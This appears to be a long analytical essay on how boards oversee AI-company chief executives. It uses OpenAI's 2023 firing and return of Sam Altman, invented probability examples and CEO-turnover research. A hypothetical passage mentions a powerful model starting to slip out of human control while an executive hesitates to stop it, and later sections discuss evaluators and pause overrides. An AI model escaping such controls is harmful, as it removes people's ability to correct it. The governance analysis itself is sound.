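| No warning of ChatGPT's launch | Toner's interview and Hagey's reporting | OpenAI's chair did not address it when he replied to Toner |
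| One GPT-4 approval out of three, and the India test | Hagey's interviews | A general denial that he misled the directors |
| False claim about McCauley's view of Toner | Unnamed sources and Hagey's reporting | Altman remembered it differently |
| False claim about the legal department | Murati's sworn evidence | Altman disagreed with her assessment of him |

Sworn evidence is more reliable than an unnamed source because witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. Murati testified under oath about what Altman had told her and whether it was true, but neither she nor anyone else could testify to what he was thinking. If he told her something false, he might have misunderstood a lawyer rather than lied.

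Some of the memo's claims were weaker still. One was about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had told Murati, who told Sutskever, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Nor had Sutskever spoken to Jason Kwon, whose opinion was at issue in the legal-department episode, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. A lawyer asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending the model through that review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," Sutskever answered, though he had thought at the time that he did. He still considered second-hand knowledge useful as a reason to investigate further.

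The directors did not present any one of these episodes as decisive. Toner testified that they saw a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, and "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026). In her 2024 interview, she said Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

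If the directors were right to doubt him, they had good grounds to act even without proving that any particular statement was a lie, because directors cannot use their power sensibly when they cannot believe their main source of information. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. He also thought a board should not tolerate an executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts, but his point about information does not depend on who paid him.

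A pattern of incidents can also mislead directors. Once they suspect somebody of lying, they are likely to read an ordinary misunderstanding as another lie. Whether ten reported incidents are stronger evidence than one depends on whether the reports came from independent sources.

### Why ends are harder to detect than conduct

All of this evidence was about how Altman behaved and whether he was candid. It did not establish what he ultimately wanted. His co-founders Brockman and Sutskever had asked him that directly during a dispute over control in 2017, writing, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it affect your political goals?" Altman testified that he had been thinking of running for governor of California, according to The Mendocino Voice.

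It was a sensible question, but a false yes sounds the same as a truthful one. Hiding an aim is also much easier than hiding a deal. An executive who secretly profits from a lease needs a company to receive the rent, a bank account and probably an accountant, while Gray could hide an aim just by no longer talking about AI successors at dinner.

An executive might not have to hide anything. Suppose he moves 30% of the company's computing budget into making models more autonomous, and tells the board that autonomous models will cure diseases sooner. He believes this. He also likes the idea that such models will eventually manage without people, which he sees as part of the same good future. The directors could check his whole presentation and find nothing false. People who sincerely hold goals that differ from the company's mission will often describe those goals as the mission, because they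 believe the two are the same.

The other difficulty is that loyal and disloyal executives have reasons to do the same things for years. Lena runs a company similar to Gray's, but she wants humans to stay in control of AI. Both recruit good researchers, raise money, and keep their models safe enough to sell, since a disaster would ruin either company. After five years, directors comparing the two executives' records would struggle to tell which one was loyal. The difference appears when a powerful model starts to slip out of control and Gray hesitates to stop it. If Gray expects to hesitate, he has an extra reason to behave well until the directors can no longer stop him.

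Directors can try to bring that day forward by finding a smaller decision on which the two would differ, such as whether to give a board committee the sole power to shut down a model. This would take away something Gray wants but little that Lena values. But Lena might refuse because she thinks a committee would be too slow, and Gray might agree because he expects to choose its members. His refusal would be a warning sign, as would a habit of punishing critics, but some loyal executives do these things too.

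Political skill may be very common among AI chief executives. Sutskever testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing this person will be like choosing between politicians. If he is right, directors can learn very little about an executive's aims from skilful manoeuvring, because almost everyone who gets the job can do it.

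### How much a warning sign is worth

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of chief executives diverge from their company's mission, and a warning sign, such as misleading the board about a safety review, appears in 60% of those who diverge and 10% of those who don't.

Out of 1,000 chief executives, 50 diverge, and 30 of them show the sign. The other 950 are loyal, and 95 of them show it too. If a board sees the sign, the probability that its executive diverges is therefore 30 out of 125, or 24%. The sign is six times as common among diverging executives, but most executives who show it are loyal because there are so many more loyal executives.

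Now suppose the board sees a second sign with the same frequencies, and that the two signs are independent among both diverging and loyal executives, so that within each group, showing one makes an executive no more likely to show the other. Of the 50 who diverge, 18 show both signs (60% of 60%). Of the 950 who are loyal, an average of 9.5 show both (10% of 10%). The probability of divergence rises to 18/27.5, or about 65%.

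The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds start at 1 to 19, and each independent sign multiplies them by 6, the ratio of 60% to 10%. One sign makes them 6 to 19, and two make them 36 to 19.

The second multiplication is valid only if the second sign adds new information. Both signs might be reports from the same colleague, who has misread the executive and repeats the misreading in a second story. In the extreme case, she tells both stories about every executive who is the subject of the first. All 125 executives who showed the first sign then also show the second, and the probability stays at 24%.

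The truth is usually somewhere in between. Suppose that, after the first report, the colleague makes a second report about 80% of the diverging executives and 50% of the loyal ones. That leaves 24 diverging executives and 47.5 loyal ones, so the probability that an executive reported twice is diverging is about 34%.

| What the board has | Diverging | Loyal | Probability of divergence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
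| One sign | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Two independent signs | 18 | 9.5 | 65% |
| Two signs from one source, partly overlapping | 24 | 47.5 | 34% |
| Two signs from one source, fully overlapping | 30 | 95 | 24% |

Sutskever's memo is an example of many signs coming from one source. He testified that he got most or all of the screenshots from Murati, that he "fully believed" what she told him, and that it did not occur to him to speak to the people the memo named. The directors heard from both executives, but on many points Sutskever was repeating Murati. If they treated the memo's dozens of examples as independent, they were far too confident.

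The overlap was not complete, though. Genuine screenshots of Altman's own words are evidence whatever one thinks of Murati, although she chose which ones to pass on. Sutskever knew some things first-hand, such as the conflicting accounts he said Altman had given him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, of how the company would be run. The directors themselves were the source for several of the most important items. Toner had checked the GPT-4 approvals, and McCauley knew what she had and had not said about Toner, so even without the memo they had reason to doubt Altman's candour.

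Informants also filter information. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him. Bloomberg News reported that Sutskever's responsibilities had shrunk that October. An ally of Altman would probably have picked different screenshots, though that doesn't make Sutskever's evidence false.

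In the invented example, the absence of the sign lowers the probability of divergence from 5% to about 2%, because only 20 diverging executives don't show it, compared with 855 loyal ones. But this assumes that diverging executives can't suppress the sign. If those like Gray hide so well that only 10% of them show it, the same rate as among loyal executives, the board learns nothing from its presence or absence, and the probability stays at 5%.

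### Getting information past the chief executive

The cheapest remedy is probably for the board to hire a small staff of its own. Toner had to check Altman's claim about three approvals herself, while holding another job. Two or three employees with permanent access to the safety records could do that before every meeting. They should report to the outside directors, who should also set their pay, because people who hope for a promotion from the chief executive will be reluctant to embarrass him. This staff would be good at catching false statements about conduct but would not help much with Gray, whose reports are accurate.

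Independent lawyers can go further, because they can interview people. OpenAI's directors had lawyers, and Toner said that they told almost nobody else what they were considering, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them. Their fear was reasonable, but it meant that the memo's author left its claims largely unchecked, since any extra interview might have alerted Altman. The author had suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, and he testified that he did not know whether they had. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

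A board could avoid much of this conflict between checking and secrecy by making interviews routine. If its lawyers spoke in confidence to 20 senior employees every six months, nobody could infer from an interview that the chief executive was in trouble. Kwon could then have answered a question about the safety review without knowing why it mattered. Routine interviews would also give directors several separate sources, which are much more useful than a longer memo from one.

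Employees need some protection if they are to speak first. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It bars their employers from punishing them for telling the authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share that report with the person accused.

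This last provision is particularly useful to a board because reports can reach the directors without going through the chief executive. But the law covers catastrophic risks and broken safety rules, and much of what worried OpenAI's directors was neither. A safety engineer who reported that the company had skipped a review it had publicly promised would have a good claim to protection, but an executive who complained that her boss told different people opposite things probably would not. Nor would Gray's dinner guest, since an opinion about digital successors is not the kind of danger the law covers. A quarterly report may also come too late if the launch is next week. Directors who want to hear about an executive's candour and aims would have to set up a wider channel themselves and promise to protect the people who use it.

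In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company can notice things a visiting tester would miss, such as a test staff quietly cancelled or a powerful model the company uses internally but never releases. She can also question the engineers without waiting for a summary from their managers.

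How much this helps directors depends on whom the evaluators report to. If they report to the chief executive, he can filter their findings, like other reports, before directors see them. The two promises came from chief executives, who could presumably withdraw them or choose friendly evaluators unless somebody else has a say in those decisions. A board could deal with this by signing the contract itself, meeting the evaluators without the chief executive present and requiring its own consent before anyone ends their access. It should also rotate the evaluators, because people who spend years beside a company's staff tend to adopt the staff's outlook.

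Embedded evaluators could be present when Gray's aims began to affect a decision, provided that the company records such decisions, though they could not tell what he was thinking any better than his directors can. Sharma proposes requiring anyone who overrides a pause to give their name and reasons in writing before the release. If Gray had to do the same before keeping a dangerous model running, an evaluator could send his reasons to the directors the same day. The directors would then have to act faster than a part-time board usually does.

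## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's directors acted quickly once they had decided to dismiss Sam Altman. They dismissed him on Friday, November 17, 2023, and by the following Wednesday he was chief executive again. The directors completed four of the five steps that Gray's board faced, but they could not make the dismissal last.

### The vote

Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. Toner later said all four had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", which she called an unworkable position for a board, according to Fortune (2024).

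The four directors who voted to remove Altman were the smallest possible majority of the six-member board. Three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had recently left, and the board had not replaced them. With nine members, a majority would have required five votes.

The OpenAI nonprofit's bylaws also gave its directors a power that Gray's directors lack. A majority could remove a fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The four could therefore dismiss Altman as chief executive and take away his board seat on the same day. They removed Brockman from the board too, so only the four who had voted for the removals remained.

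The board gave almost nobody warning that it was dismissing Altman. He was watching the Las Vegas Grand Prix when he learned of it on a video call at about noon Pacific time, five to ten minutes before the decision took effect. Sutskever told Brockman within the next half hour. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, heard about a minute before the public announcement. Other investors had no advance notice, and most of the staff presumably found out when the public did.

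The directors wrote in their announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered them in doing their job. They gave no examples. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and said they expected a "seamless transition".

### Five days

Brockman resigned within hours of the announcement on November 17, although the directors had expected him to stay on as president and report to Murati. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more departures that day, including research director Jakub Pachocki's. Microsoft was calm at first, saying that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023), and the dismissal might still have held at that point.

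By Saturday, November 18, investors were pressing for Altman's return, reportedly including Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Microsoft. Altman was at his house in San Francisco, planning his return with lawyers, a communications consultant and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. He insisted that every director who had voted against him resign. The directors agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but let the deadline for doing so pass.

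That weekend OpenAI's board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Sutskever testified in 2025 that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership under the proposal. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, on Saturday or Sunday, but did not know which company had approached the other first. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever recalled that Anthropic had expressed "excitement". Anthropic also raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

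Sutskever said that he was very unhappy about the merger but that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. Toner publicly disputed his account after the testimony came out, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Whoever proposed it, the merger would have given the directors an experienced chief executive at very short notice. But he would have come from a competitor, and Toner had co-written a paper praising that competitor a month before. Altman's allies were already calling the dismissal a coup.

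On Sunday, November 19, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. Murati, whom the directors had appointed two days earlier, wanted to rehire both men. At some point during his absence, Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

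The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. At least two other technology executives had reportedly turned the job down. Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. The same day, OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join them unless the board stepped down. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed it. Sutskever also signed, and he publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

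After Sutskever reversed his position, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held three of the board's four votes, since Altman and Brockman were no longer directors. They could have kept refusing to reinstate Altman for as long as they liked.

Altman and the board reached an agreement on Tuesday, November 21. Altman would return as chief executive, with a new board of D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers and, as chair, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Most accounts date his return to November 22. Fortune (2023) reported that he confirmed the terms in a message to staff on November 29 and added that Microsoft would send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

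### Where the pressure came from

The directors gave way because they expected to be left in control of a company with almost no employees. Nobody had outvoted them or overruled them in court.

**Staff shares.** The outside directors owned no part of OpenAI, so that money would not influence their judgment. Many employees did own shares, and they were about to sell some in a tender offer led by Thrive Capital. The offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let employees sell shares to investors without waiting for a stock-market listing. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and several investors considered writing down their stakes to zero.

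Suppose an engineer could sell her shares for $2 million but would get nothing if the sale fell through. If her signature made the sale just a tenth of a percentage point more likely, signing would be worth $2,000 to her and would take a minute. She would also have little to fear from the directors, who could hardly punish all 745 signers.

This does not prove that employees signed for the money. Many probably admired Altman or resented directors who would not explain themselves, and few people want to be the only one on their team who hasn't signed. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Sutskever, who also owned shares, testified that he had not worried about losing them.

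Microsoft strengthened the OpenAI employees' threat to resign together. Such threats are often weak, because each employee has to find a new job and they may never work together again. AI researchers also need enormous computing power, which few employers can supply. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and it offered to hire the staff at their existing pay, so they could have carried on with much the same work alongside the same colleagues.

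Microsoft did this without a seat on the board, and it did not need to threaten to cut off OpenAI's access to computing power. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders for being "ready to welcome all of us if we couldn't achieve our primary goal".

The offer also changed what the directors could achieve by refusing to reinstate Altman. Dismissing him on Friday had removed him as leader of the team building OpenAI's models, but by Monday he was likely to lead most of the same team at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss him.

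The directors had chosen Murati in advance to succeed Altman, but they seem to have misjudged what she wanted. Although most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her, she testified in 2026 that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said, according to Khaleej Times.

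Altman's senior team could probably have run OpenAI without him, and he wrote afterwards that it was "clearly ready" to do so. But the team did not want to, and the directors could not easily have found this out beforehand, because anyone they asked might have told Altman. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

The directors never published the memo or explained what Altman had been less than candid about. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article, complained that in the first few days not even the board would give its exact reasons. An internal memo ruled out malfeasance, which made the dismissal even harder to understand.

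The directors had plausible reasons for staying silent. Much of the memo was second-hand, and publicly accusing someone of lying risks a lawsuit. Publishing the screenshots would also have exposed Murati as their main source while she was running the company for them. But employees then had to decide whether to believe a vague accusation, from people they rarely saw, about a chief executive they knew. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, said he would investigate why they had dismissed Altman.

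Customers also wavered, and more than 100 reportedly contacted Anthropic during the crisis. Altman later told staff that OpenAI had not lost any customers or employees.

### Whether destroying OpenAI could serve its mission

At one meeting during the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever, who was there, testified that Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He recalled her putting it even more bluntly.

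She had a point, because OpenAI's mission is about what artificial general intelligence does for humanity, and the company could fail while the mission succeeds. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project in some circumstances. Directors who would never accept the company's collapse would also have to give in to any executive who could credibly threaten to cause it.

The trouble was that the collapse would not have stopped the work. Once Microsoft had made its offer, the directors had to compare three outcomes:

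- Altman returns to OpenAI, and a nonprofit board can still dismiss him.
- The staff scatter among many companies, and the work slows down.
- The staff move to Microsoft together and continue under Altman, with no nonprofit in charge.

A director who thought OpenAI was moving too fast might prefer to see the company collapse and its team disperse than to see it survive. But the employees were threatening to move to Microsoft together, which on almost any view was worse for the mission than OpenAI surviving. Toner's argument that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission was strong only if the team would break up too. It is not clear whether she made the argument before or after Microsoft's offer.

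The remark did not persuade the people who heard it, and the executives continued to press for Altman's return. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no. For employees, the remark also meant that at least one director was prepared to let them lose their jobs and shares.

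### The WilmerHale review

The investigation that Altman had accepted began on December 8, 2023, when a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the result on March 8, 2024.

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman led to the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had acted quickly, without telling key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They expected his removal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor also told journalists that the review found the old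 board had acted in good faith.

These findings are compatible with almost any opinion of the dismissal. The phrases "did not mandate removal" and "broad discretion" are weak defences of Altman and the directors respectively, because very little that a chief executive does would oblige a board to remove him, and a board's discretion covers poor decisions as well as good ones. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) emphasised the directors' mistakes, but a reader could as easily have emphasised the finding that their public statement was accurate.

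WilmerHale found that the decision to dismiss Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or about the pace of development. This is surprising, because the directors' complaints included his statements about GPT-4's safety approvals. The finding and the complaint are probably compatible, since the directors may have minded that they could not trust what he told them about a safety review, without thinking that GPT-4 itself was dangerous.

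The public evidence is limited because OpenAI published only its own summary of the review, about 500 words long. It did not publish the interviews or documents, or say whether any of Altman's disputed statements was false. Altman later recalled that the new directors were briefed orally on the details, but someone involved disputed this.

Taylor and Summers, who made up the committee that chose WilmerHale and oversaw its review, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. A damning report would have reopened that agreement. Altman had also thanked both men for putting "their lives on hold" during the crisis. But Sutskever, who had more reason than most to want Altman's conduct examined, testified that he knew of nothing that called their independence into question.

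### Who controlled the board afterwards

For the first few months after Altman's return, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo controlled the OpenAI nonprofit by majority vote. Neither Altman nor any investor, including Microsoft, had a vote.

When the review ended in March 2024, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. He now had one of seven votes. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo was still on the board.

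On paper, the board had as much power over Altman as before, and it was less dependent on OpenAI's employees, since Altman was the only one who was a director. It also added a hotline for anonymous complaints, a stricter policy on conflicts of interest and a committee on the mission. The new directors had much more experience of running large organisations than the old ones, so investors and staff would probably have taken a second dismissal more seriously.

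But the new directors also knew what had happened to their predecessors. Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". A board that has just endorsed its chief executive so strongly, after a long investigation, needs new evidence to change its mind credibly.

### Poor execution, weak grounds or a hopeless structure

People who have studied the episode disagree about why the dismissal failed. Many blame the way the directors carried it out. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, drawing on Keach Hagey's book, concludes that the directors came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. The directors also had no willing successor and gave Microsoft only a minute's notice, which supports this explanation. They had prepared a case against Altman without planning how the company would run after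 he left. Sutskever thought the process was rushed, although he testified in 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

Others think that the grounds were too weak. The best evidence for this view is that Murati and Sutskever both wanted Altman back by Monday. If the two people who knew the material best did not think it justified the consequences, publishing it might not have changed many minds among the staff. To keep even half of the 770 employees, the directors would have had to win over about 360 of the people who signed the letter.

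Still, neither Murati nor Sutskever withdrew what they had said about Altman. They seem to have changed their minds, if at all, about whether the company could survive without him, not about whether he had been candid. Any such change reflects the strength of the threat more than the weakness of the evidence. The verdict in Elon Musk's lawsuit does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman either. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's shift from its original nonprofit form.

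The bleakest explanation is that no board in that position could have held out. The article in Scientific American described the nonprofit as a firewall that could not withstand "raw money power". The speed of the collapse fits this account. Within three days, nearly all the employees had threatened to leave and a supplier had offered to hire them, and the directors' legal authority had not prevented either.

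But OpenAI's board has dismissed a chief executive only once, and the directors made so many mistakes that the case is a poor test of the structure. Fewer employees would have signed the letter against a board with a committed successor, a prepared explanation and the support of a few senior researchers. Such a board might also have persuaded Microsoft to stand by its first statement. The directors' resistance did secure a review, keep Altman off the board for more than three months and keep D'Angelo on it.

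The explanations are also connected, because the secrecy that protected the directors against Altman kept them from recruiting a successor or preparing the staff. If they were right that he would have defeated an open plan, they could not have fixed the execution without risking the dismissal itself. That is a structural problem, though a narrower one than the power of money. Poor execution probably explains why the board lost within five days, but the shares and Microsoft's offer would have put even a careful board in serious danger.

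The dispute was over Altman's candour, so it did not test what happens when a chief executive's goals differ from the organisation's. The directors did not claim that Altman rejected OpenAI's mission, and he insisted throughout that he was serving it. Some of his colleagues thought he was commercialising AI too quickly, but this would be a disagreement about risk or means, and WilmerHale found that it was not the reason for the dismissal.

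Like OpenAI's board, Gray's directors would face staff who own shares and large companies eager to hire those staff. They would have less evidence of wrongdoing, since Gray has told no lies, but their explanation would be much easier to understand than "not consistently candid". They could say that he hopes machines will replace humanity, and play the recording. Some engineers who would forgive a chief executive for misleading his board might not want to work for someone with that view. Others might agree with him, or care more about the value of their shares.

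## When boards dismiss chief executives and when they cannot

OpenAI's directors found out how hard Sam Altman was to replace only after they had dismissed him. A chief executive who already looks that hard to replace may never face a dismissal vote, because he can use his position to influence who sits on the board.

### How success weakens a board

Chief executives usually have some say in choosing directors, yet some boards still monitor them well. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, explained this with a model of bargaining between a chief executive and the directors already in place. In outline, it has four steps:

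1. The directors begin with a rough estimate of the chief executive's ability and revise it as the company's results come in.
2. They compare him with the successor they could expect to hire, and dismiss him if the successor looks better.
3. If he looks better, he and the directors bargain, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacancies on the board. He prefers less independent directors, who are less likely to dismiss him. The further ahead of possible successors he seems, the more he can ask for.
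4. The new board decides how closely to monitor him. Less independent directors look less closely, so they are less likely to discover that the estimate was wrong.

A chief executive's success gives her board less reason to monitor her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successor would be worth 50 to the company, and the directors think their chief executive is equally likely to be worth 40 or 80. Her average value is 60, only 10 more than the successor's. An investigation would reveal her true value, and half the time it would let the directors replace her with a successor worth 10 more, so it is worth 5 to them. After a record year, they put the chance that she is worth 80 at 90%. Her average value rises to 76 and her lead over the successor to 26, so she can ask for more. An investigation is now worth only 1, because it would probably confirm what the directors already believe.

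Nobody in this example behaves badly or foolishly. The process can also reverse, since a bad year shrinks her lead and lets the directors insist on more independent colleagues. In *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) surveyed later research and concluded that boards appear to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. They also found that a board's make-up was related to its decisions about replacing chief executives, but not to the company's performance.

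Much of the model fits an AI company. Altman made his return conditional on the resignation of the directors who had voted against him, and three of the four left, so the model's third step happened unusually fast. But his bargaining power came mainly from employees who threatened to follow him, whereas in the model it comes from perceived ability. An executive with loyal staff may therefore be able to ask for even more than his talent would justify.

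The model fits less well where the chief executive has no say in who fills board vacancies. A trust that elects directors could keep the chief executive out of that choice, provided the trustees do not let him make it for them.

The assumption that fits worst is that directors can learn what they need to know from results. Good results would not help Gray's directors distinguish him from a loyal executive like Lena. But he could use those results to get a friendlier board, which would pay less attention to both his aims and his ability while his company grew more powerful.

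### How often boards dismiss

The finance professor Lucian Taylor said in The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) that about 2% of chief executives at Fortune 500 companies are fired each year, but that nobody had a benchmark for judging whether that was too few. Taylor tried to supply one in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010). He built a model in which directors gradually learn how able their chief executive is and replacing him is costly. He then calculated how high that cost would have to be for directors to fire chief executives as rarely as they do.

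Taylor found that boards behave as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. Only a small part of this seems to be a real cost to the company, such as severance pay. He attributed most of it to entrenchment, meaning that boards keep some executives whom shareholders would rather see fired. In his model, removing entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3% if nothing else changed. He warned that something else might well change, because shareholders may have accepted a friendly board to attract a talented executive.

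The $200 million figure is inferred from how rarely boards fire chief executives, and firings are hard to count. Companies do not have to say truthfully why an executive left, and both sides usually want the departure to look voluntary. Researchers therefore guess from the executive's age, the timing and press reports, and typically classify between 13% and 21% of departures as forced.

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, estimated how many departing chief executives would have stayed if their companies had done well. Their main sample covers 2,727 departures at 2,977 listed companies between 1993 and 2011. They ranked the companies by stock returns over about three years, adjusted for industry. In the best-performing tenth, about 7.7% of chief executives left each year, and the researchers assumed that these departures had nothing to do with performance. In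 the worst-performing tenth, 18.7% left each year.

Some executives at the worst companies would have left anyway, so the chance that poor performance caused a departure there is (18.7 − 7.7)/(100 − 7.7), or about 12% a year. The average across all companies was 4.4%, which accounts for 38% of departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even at the best companies, gave a share of 55%.

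Far more chief executives therefore leave because of bad results than are counted as fired, although the larger figure includes people who quit without pressure from the board. If many of the uncounted departures were really dismissals, boards are less reluctant to fire chief executives than Taylor estimated. Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards respond to performance over the last three or four years and largely ignore older results. This contradicts the standard model, in which directors slowly learn about a chief executive's ability, which never changes.

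Their results also weaken one piece of evidence for entrenchment. On the usual classification, forced departures fall from 4.6% a year in a chief executive's second year to 1.0% from the seventeenth year onwards. Researchers had attributed this decline to executives gaining power over their boards. But almost all methods of classifying departures assume that an executive of retirement age left voluntarily. Departures caused by poor performance fall much less, from 7.0% to 5.3% over the same period. Long-serving executives may have some extra protection, but poor results still put their jobs at risk.

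Boards are not very good at separating skill from luck. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan examined 875 forced departures between 1993 and 2009. They found that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs when their whole industry had done badly, even though that was hardly their fault. By the same reasoning, chief executives in booming industries probably get unearned credit.

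### Why profit is a poor guide to the mission

A board that cares about profit gets evidence every quarter and can compare its company with dozens of others, but a board that cares about humanity's long-term benefit has neither advantage. If an executive's choices lead to disaster in eight years, the directors can't wait for the bad result before replacing him, as an ordinary board can.

Profit can even mislead directors. Suppose Gray cuts safety testing and his company launches two months before its rivals. The stock rises and his directors gain confidence in him, when a mission-bound director should be getting worried.

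Even with evidence of misconduct, a board might not dismiss a chief executive whose company is doing well. Jenter and Lewellen studied chief executive departures after four kinds of corporate misconduct, after activist campaigns, and after large investors left. Departures linked to poor performance rose sharply, but other departures did not. These events seem to make boards less patient with bad results, so that a smaller fall in the stock price is enough to lead to dismissal. An executive whose company is doing very well would face much less of that impatience.

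The figures come from boards whose main concern was shareholders' returns. Mission-bound directors might behave differently, and may be willing to dismiss a chief executive who is making money, as OpenAI's outside directors were. But too few mission-bound boards exist to estimate how often they act.

Delaware law does not require bad results before a board can dismiss a chief executive. In April 2026 the state's Court of Chancery upheld, after a trial, the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas, who ran his family's supermarket company (Chancery Pulse, 2026). The judge in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* accepted that Demoulas was a good operator and that the directors had not dismissed him because of problems with the business. He wrote that running the business well "is not the only dimension of a CEO's job". The directors had acted in good faith, so the business judgment rule, under which courts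 leave honest and informed decisions to the board, protected them.

Gray's directors could rely on the same principle, but winning in court would not keep his staff at their desks.

### When a walkout should stop a dismissal

The values in this example are invented. Suppose the directors score their company by how much good it does for the mission. It is worth 100 under a new leader, 60 under the present one and 20 if the staff walk out after his dismissal. Let *w* be the chance of a walkout. If the directors dismiss him, the expected value is

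100(1 − *w*) + 20*w* = 100 − 80*w*.

This is more than 60 only if *w* is less than 0.5. Directors who expect most of the staff to leave do better to keep him, even though they are sure a new leader would be an improvement.

If the company would still be worth 70 after a walkout, the expected value of dismissing the chief executive is 100 − 30*w*, where *w* is the probability of a walkout. Even if a walkout is certain, dismissal is worth 70, which is more than the 60 the board would get by keeping him.

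| Value after a walkout | When dismissal is worthwhile |
|---:|---|
| 20 | Walkout less than 50% likely |
| 40 | Walkout less than 67% likely |
| 50 | Walkout less than 80% likely |
| 70 | Always |

To accept the figure of 70, a director must believe that the mission is better off with the company ruined than with it intact under its present leader. Thinking that he is a bad leader, or that someone else would be better, is not enough. The director must expect that without the company, both the rest of the industry and the staff in their next jobs would do less harm.

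When staff threaten to quit over a chief executive's dismissal, as at OpenAI, much depends on whether they would scatter or leave together. Say a walkout is worth 90 to the mission if they scatter and 10 if they follow their old leader. A director who values the walkout at 70 must then think scattering is 75% likely (0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70). If she thinks the chance is one in eight, the value is 20. After Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, an estimate of 75% would have been very hard to defend.

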